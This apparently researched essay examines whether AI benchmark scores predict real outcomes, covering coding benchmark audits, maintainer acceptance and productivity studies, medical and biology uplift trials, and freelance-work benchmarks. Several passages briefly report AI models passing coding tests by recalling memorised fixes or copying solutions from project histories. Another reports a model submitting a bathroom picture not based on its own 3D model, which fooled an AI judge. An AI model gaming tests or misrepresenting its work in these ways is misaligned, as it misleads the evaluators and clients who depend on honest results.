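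A model that scores 99% on a benchmark probably isn't among the weakest, unless its developer trained it for that test. How much more we can conclude from the score depends on how many other models match it. Suppose performance on two benchmarks follows normal curves with a correlation of 0.79, except that the easier benchmark has a ceiling. If only the best 2% of models reach the ceiling, they will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on the harder benchmark, compared with about 0.6 if half of all models reach it.

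## Do coding benchmark scores predict usable software?

Most of the evidence so far compares one test with another. In software, researchers have also studied whether a project would accept code that passes a test, and whether that code helps finish software sooner.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known coding benchmark. Its 500 items come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In each case, someone reported a problem, known as an issue, and a programmer fixed it with a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and, if they approve it, merge into the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that its own fix has to pass.

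The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of its problems, with three experts per problem, and published a selection of 500 in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of those 500 problems still had errors. Epoch now labels the 500-problem benchmark "Flawed".

### Errors in both directions

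In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

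In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a good fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the issue didn't mention. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three faults.

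The 138 were hard cases, so 59.4% isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. That share of the 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 by working from the issue alone, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. That would largely explain why progress had slowed.

Some models got past such tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its fix when given only the item's ID number. The other two also recalled fixes they could only have learned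 in training. This is strong evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

Scores can also be too high because the tests miss mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to cover code that the old tests never ran and to catch plausible but wrong fixes that the old tests accepted. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such work, the added tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (code changes submitted by models) that had previously passed, or about 20%. But stricter tests can reject good patches. In 53 of the 500 problems, the first version of the added tests depended on details of the original fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

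Over-strict tests lower scores, while lenient tests and contamination raise them. These errors don't cancel out, and they can rank models in the wrong order. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass an over-strict test that a better model fails because the fix wasn't in its training data.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public tasks come from projects with licences that make companies less likely to train on the code, and other tasks come from private company code. The best models initially solved about 23% of the public tasks, compared with more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

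A day after the recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported problems found in a Claude-assisted check of 100 random tasks. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task was to let people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task's tests required code to treat the true statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false, so correct code would fail.

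By July, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported its own audit, in which an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The top model's score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the human engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and on other tasks the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions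 from the projects' records of past changes.

Later audits also found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 tasks, though not necessarily the same 200 that OpenAI flagged. It repaired some and discarded others, leaving 642. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which needed reliable tests for another purpose, kept 461 after its quality check. The standards differed, but each audit of the full set questioned more than a quarter of the tasks.

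These audits rely heavily on people or models to read and judge the tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checks such judgements by running code. It loosens only the suspect requirement in a test, then regrades patches that had failed. If the requirement was the problem, some should now pass. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers needed to compare the results with those from loosening a test they hadn't first judged too strict. They also found that on tasks flagged as over-strict, 90% of failing patches failed only the tests of the requested change and broke nothing else, compared with 51% on tasks that weren't flagged.

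### What maintainers would accept

Even a faultless set of tests checks only what the code does. Maintainers also have to read the code and change it later, so they may reject a patch that works. In March 2026 METR published a study that compared whether patches passed the tests with whether maintainers would accept them.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 of the 500 issues, and accepted each patch or requested changes. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or a model. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

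Maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. So maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with about seven in ten human fixes.

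METR's standard error doesn't include uncertainty about the human baseline. With 47 patches, the 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 54% to 80%. At those extremes, the average gap would be about 16 or 29 points, so its size is uncertain, but noise in the baseline can't account for all of it.

METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. In a side check, maintainers approved failed patches for only one of 27 issues. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that the tests reject good fixes more often on hard problems. If so, METR's estimate of the gap is somewhat too large.

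Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some didn't properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and others were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The last reason matters much less to someone who only wants a working program. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models.

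The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so this difference may partly reflect how strict that person was.

METR also converted the results under both standards into time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are less reliable than the acceptance rates, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

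METR found a clear gap between test scores and acceptance rates but couldn't establish whether it was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

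METR doesn't present these results as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a pull request after review. An instruction to follow the project's style might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized some of the human fixes. Newer models may do better, so the 24-point gap isn't a reliable correction for scores from late 2026.

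### Whether the code saves time

A patch that maintainers would reject can still be useful. In August 2025 METR published a smaller study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix on average, while the original programmers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task. The estimate is rough and rests on only four patches, but it suggests that starting from a flawed patch can save a programmer time.

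To find out whether AI saves time overall, researchers have to compare people working with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

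In a trial with expert developers working on code they knew well, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which is a reason to distrust users' own estimates of time saved. The best models at the time solved about 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so scores in that range didn't guarantee that a model would save experts time on familiar code.

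The 19% figure is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include a slowdown.

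The follow-up probably also missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

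### More code and somewhat more software

Larger studies from 2026 follow code further, through review and release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. It covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

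| Measure | Change after adopting agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% |
| Pull requests | +65% |
| Releases of finished software | +20% |

Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 140% and the number of releases by 30%. Adding agents that work on their own brings the rise in commits to 180%, but comparing that figure with the 30% is less fair because, as MIT Sloan notes, the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases.

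The researchers' explanation is that human work holds up the later stages. They use a standard formula for inputs that depend on each other. A simple version with equal weights is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Producing software takes both code, which AI helps to write, and human effort to review and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At that value, if the two inputs start at equal levels and human effort stays fixed, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. A model's coding score could therefore rise a long way with little effect on the amount of software released.

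More releases don't necessarily mean more software that people use, either. The number of new apps grew in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The data don't show whether this is because many of the new apps are poor or because users haven't found them yet. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

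*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks and projects didn't rise significantly, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

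Much of the extra work seems to have gone into review. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), the time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49% in Chen and Stratton's data, and the share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. This fits METR's finding that many patches pass the tests but don't satisfy a maintainer.

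Neither study randomly assigned the tools, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results. Many of the firms had adopted agents only recently and were still learning to use them. Chen and Stratton's figures are also averages for whole firms, including developers who hardly used the tools.

Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes randomized trials of a simpler tool, an assistant that suggests code. Across three company trials with 4,867 developers, access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain why the experts in METR's first trial fared so differently. But completed tasks measure quantity, and these trials didn't establish how well the software worked afterwards.

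Coding scores can still help in judging progress. In Demirer and colleagues' data, newer kinds of tool brought larger gains in the amount of code written, and the gains followed the timing of major model launches. Better models helped people write more code. But the scores were a poor guide to how much more finished software people would produce, because they measure only one stage of the work.

### Grading by a maintainer's standards

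Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build a maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a list of criteria for each one. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before the maintainers would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

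Some criteria use ordinary tests. Others limit which files a patch may change, or use a language model to judge its style. If the model was supposed to write its own tests, the grader runs them on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. A language model can also adapt the benchmark's tests to the names a patch uses, to avoid errors like the get_annotation one.

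One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so the code would have passed a normal test. The maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings.

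Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The eight models Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version and between 17.7% and 45.5% on the new one, so the new version separates them much better.

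Patches that clear every blocker can still lose marks for style, so a score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the patches were fit to merge. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. In the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50.

FrontierCode is closer to real review than SWE-bench is, but maintainers don't read each new patch. They wrote their criteria in advance, so a model may make a mistake they didn't think of or find a good solution they didn't allow for. Cognition asks them to look for both problems by trying to write bad code that passes and good code that fails. A stronger check would be to give maintainers a fresh set of patches, as METR did, and see whether they accept the ones with high scores. It would also help to know how human programmers score, because METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes and 100%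 may be the wrong standard for a model.

Outsiders can't easily check the benchmark, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". Cognition reports that its graders make 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro's, but it applies the figure to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all errors in another. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that coding agents still need work, since it sells one.

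FrontierCode also leaves out the stage that Chen and Stratton found to be the bottleneck. Two patches can get the same score even if a reviewer needs five minutes to understand one and an hour for the other. The score can't include faults that appear months after a merge, and it doesn't measure how well a model responds when a reviewer asks for changes.

A company can instead make the tasks more realistic and keep the usual grading. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a private benchmark that Snowflake, a data company, built from 65 of its own merged pull requests. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of them (95%) in at least one of three attempts. These tasks represent Snowflake's work far better than the 12 public Python projects in SWE-bench. But both benchmarks use hidden tests to grade patches, so the result doesn't show how many of the passing patches Snowflake's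 engineers would merge or how long the reviews would take.

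## Do expert test scores predict results with patients, novices and clients?

A programmer can read and run a model's patch and discard it if it's bad. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache usually can't check the answer, and may not know which symptoms to mention. A medical exam avoids both problems because each question includes the relevant facts and a program marks the model's answer directly.

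In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described earlier.) Each participant read about a patient's symptoms, medical history and lifestyle, and made decisions as if they were that patient. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

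Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

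| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. The chatbots could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who used them did so less often than people who relied on their usual methods.

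The models scored near-perfectly only at naming conditions. They chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average, and a patient's safety depends more directly on that choice than on naming the condition. Even people who followed the models' advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

The scoring also exaggerates the gap on conditions if the models gave longer lists than people did. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Scores for level of care don't have this problem, because everyone picked one option. The gap was much smaller on that question, and participants were right about 43% of the time.

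### What got lost in the conversation

Some participants never told the models everything they needed to know. The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

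More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. Participants named a relevant condition after at most about half of the conversations in which a model mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

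The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave someone in Britain both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed errors and redirected the conversation.

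Medical training doesn't guarantee that a person will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed cases only slightly better with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than doctors using it.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted the trial's results. They used MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But a model's score on the questions for a scenario barely correlated with how well participants using that model did on the scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% and the participants using it scored below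 20%.

Noise may explain some of the missing correlation. For example, only six of the questions were about tinnitus, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points on six questions. The trial also compared only three models, too few to tell whether exam scores would help someone choose among a wider range. But noise is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 60 points.

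A simulated patient seems a more promising test because it has a conversation with the model. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times about each scenario. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

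Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. When accuracy at choosing the level of care was one percentage point higher among simulated patients, it tended to be only about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher among real ones. For naming conditions, there was almost no relationship. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model. A simulator built to ramble and forget things might predict real patients' results better, but its makers would still need to check it against real conversations.

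### Novices in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biology. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025, leading models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. But these tests consist of short tasks on a computer, and laboratory work also requires practised manual skill.

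Hong and colleagues therefore ran a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They all got four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked by themselves on five tasks that together represented a workflow with potential for misuse. The assessors didn't know who had used a model.

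The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, this result is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the completion rate.

The secondary results mostly favoured the models:

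- People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone.
- The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.
- Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-culture rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was significant (P = 0.025).
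- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

Leaving out people who stopped attending can upset the balance that random assignment creates, so the result for regular attenders is weaker evidence than its P value suggests. The 22 steps also aren't independent, because nobody reaches a late step without completing the earlier ones. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for these AI models and users.

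The benefit also depended on the task. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often got the details wrong on a task that required exact specifications. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model.

Novices gained far more from models on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study with eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet.

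The 4.16 and the 1.42 measure different things, so they don't show that the benefit was three times as large. The contrast still makes sense, because the right answer is all that a computer problem requires, while in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out.

As in the Oxford trial, the models in Zhang's study often did better alone than with a person, but the novices still gained a great deal from them. So people may benefit greatly from a model even if they don't get everything it could provide. Only a study with a control group can show whether they do.

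### Expert-judged tasks and freelance projects

Some benchmark makers have tried to make their tests resemble paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

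*GDPval* reported 47.6% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, and about 39% for GPT-5. The same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of the study's projects.

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done for clients through the website Upwork. The projects include animating product features and arranging a song for particular instruments. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

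The table shows OpenAI models with scores on both benchmarks. The later figures come from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Model | GDPval, as good as the expert or better | Remote Labor Index, acceptable to a client |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
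| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The settings and harnesses weren't identical, but that can't plausibly account for a gap of nearly 80 points. A stricter pass mark doesn't seem to be the main reason either, because both benchmarks compare the model's work with a professional's.

The kind of work explains more of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, note that GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing and usually produce documents or spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards design, video and 3D modelling, where models are weaker. The few successes in Mazeika and colleagues' first tests fit this explanation, as they included reports, code for interactive charts, logos and sound effects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing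 parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. In one failure, an agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The length of the Remote Labor Index's projects doesn't seem to explain why models struggle with them. The projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. They finished some long coding jobs in minutes but could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as writing down music by ear.

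The early scores on the Remote Labor Index may also have been too low. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The evaluators' reliability is hard to judge. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often. The researchers rechecked every success, which catches wrongly accepted work but not wrongly rejected work.

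Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index involves a real client, though evaluators for the Remote Labor Index imagine one. On both benchmarks, the model gets complete instructions and submits its work once, with no chance to ask questions or respond to feedback. Real clients leave things out, as participants in the Oxford trial did. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions for GDPval tasks to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores on these benchmarks to mean that people will delegate more work to AI, rather than that AI will take over whole jobs.

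### Checking takes time

A high GDPval score also saves less time than it seems to. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who has a model do a task, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed for checking, w is the chance that the result is good enough and H is the time the expert would need without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as an expert, so M was under five minutes. With w at 39%, T comes to about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as before. For GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the expert would have been faster without the model.

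If M and R stay the same and w rises to GPT-5.5's 84.9%, the expert becomes about 2.3 times as fast. Even a perfect score would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. An expert who skipped the check would save more time, but a GDPval score of 100% wouldn't justify that much trust in the model, because professionals make mistakes and the score would mean only that the model's work was always at least as good as theirs.

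These savings are calculated, not measured. Counting a rejected result as no help at all can make them too low. They can also be too high, because the calculations assume that the expert notices every bad result. Some bad results would matter a great deal. Other experts rated about 29% of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's as "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% as "catastrophic". Much more of it was usable but weaker than the human's work.

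### Newer models, practised users and better tools

Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are more than two years old. They accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether people would get better results from them. This uncertainty is a good reason to run the trial again, but it isn't evidence that the gap is still as large.

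There are reasons to expect improvement. A model that chooses the right level of care more than 56% of the time would give people better advice. Newer models may also be better at getting the facts they need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model, launched in September 2026, that asks focused questions when the answer could change the result. Doctors do the same with patients who don't know which symptoms matter. A trial with patients is needed to show whether this leads them to choose better care.

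People may also get better at using models. Participants in the Oxford trial had little chance to, since each had at most two scenarios. In the laboratory trial, those using models had eight weeks and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but they thought the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Over the same period, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. On the cell-culture task, neither earlier experience with language models nor heavier use of them clearly predicted who benefited, but with about 77 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed such an effect. In software, METR's first trial found a slowdown, but its follow-up with newer tools pointed to a speedup.

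The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the Remote Labor Index. In results published by the Center for AI Safety in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of 240 projects (15.8%), compared with a best score of 2.5% about eight months earlier. Some of this gain probably came from a better harness. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. The difference between the two scores therefore probably overstates how much the models themselves improved, although that distinction wouldn't matter to a client.

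GDPval has less room to show such progress. Its latest official scores are in the eighties, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra don't include it. Nobody knows how high a model could score, because experts' preferences differ. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

An AI judge that replaces human evaluators is also a proxy, and it can stop matching their judgement as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while the human evaluators scored them at 6.25% and 8.33%.

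One project shows how an AI judge could be fooled. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the difference, but the AI judge couldn't reliably operate such software. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did (correlation 0.90), so it could help track which models are better, but not how often their work would be good enough for a client.

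## Does a model behave in use as it did in the test?

In the medical trial, some people left out symptoms and others ignored good suggestions. But a model can also behave differently in use for reasons unrelated to the user. One reason is that many different models can get the same test score, and ordinary training doesn't determine which one a developer gets.

### Equal scores, different models

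D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. Developers usually check a trained model on new examples from the same source as its training data. If many possible models would do equally well on those examples, developers can't use this check to tell them apart, even if the models would behave very differently elsewhere. The one that training produces then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the model's random starting values.

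A simple case is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the daily rate

r = β − 1/D

r can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D cannot. r is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model's equations imply that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. A program that searches for the best fit will return one pair or another depending on where its search starts.

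D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then tested the copies on heavily distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies, in points |
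|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

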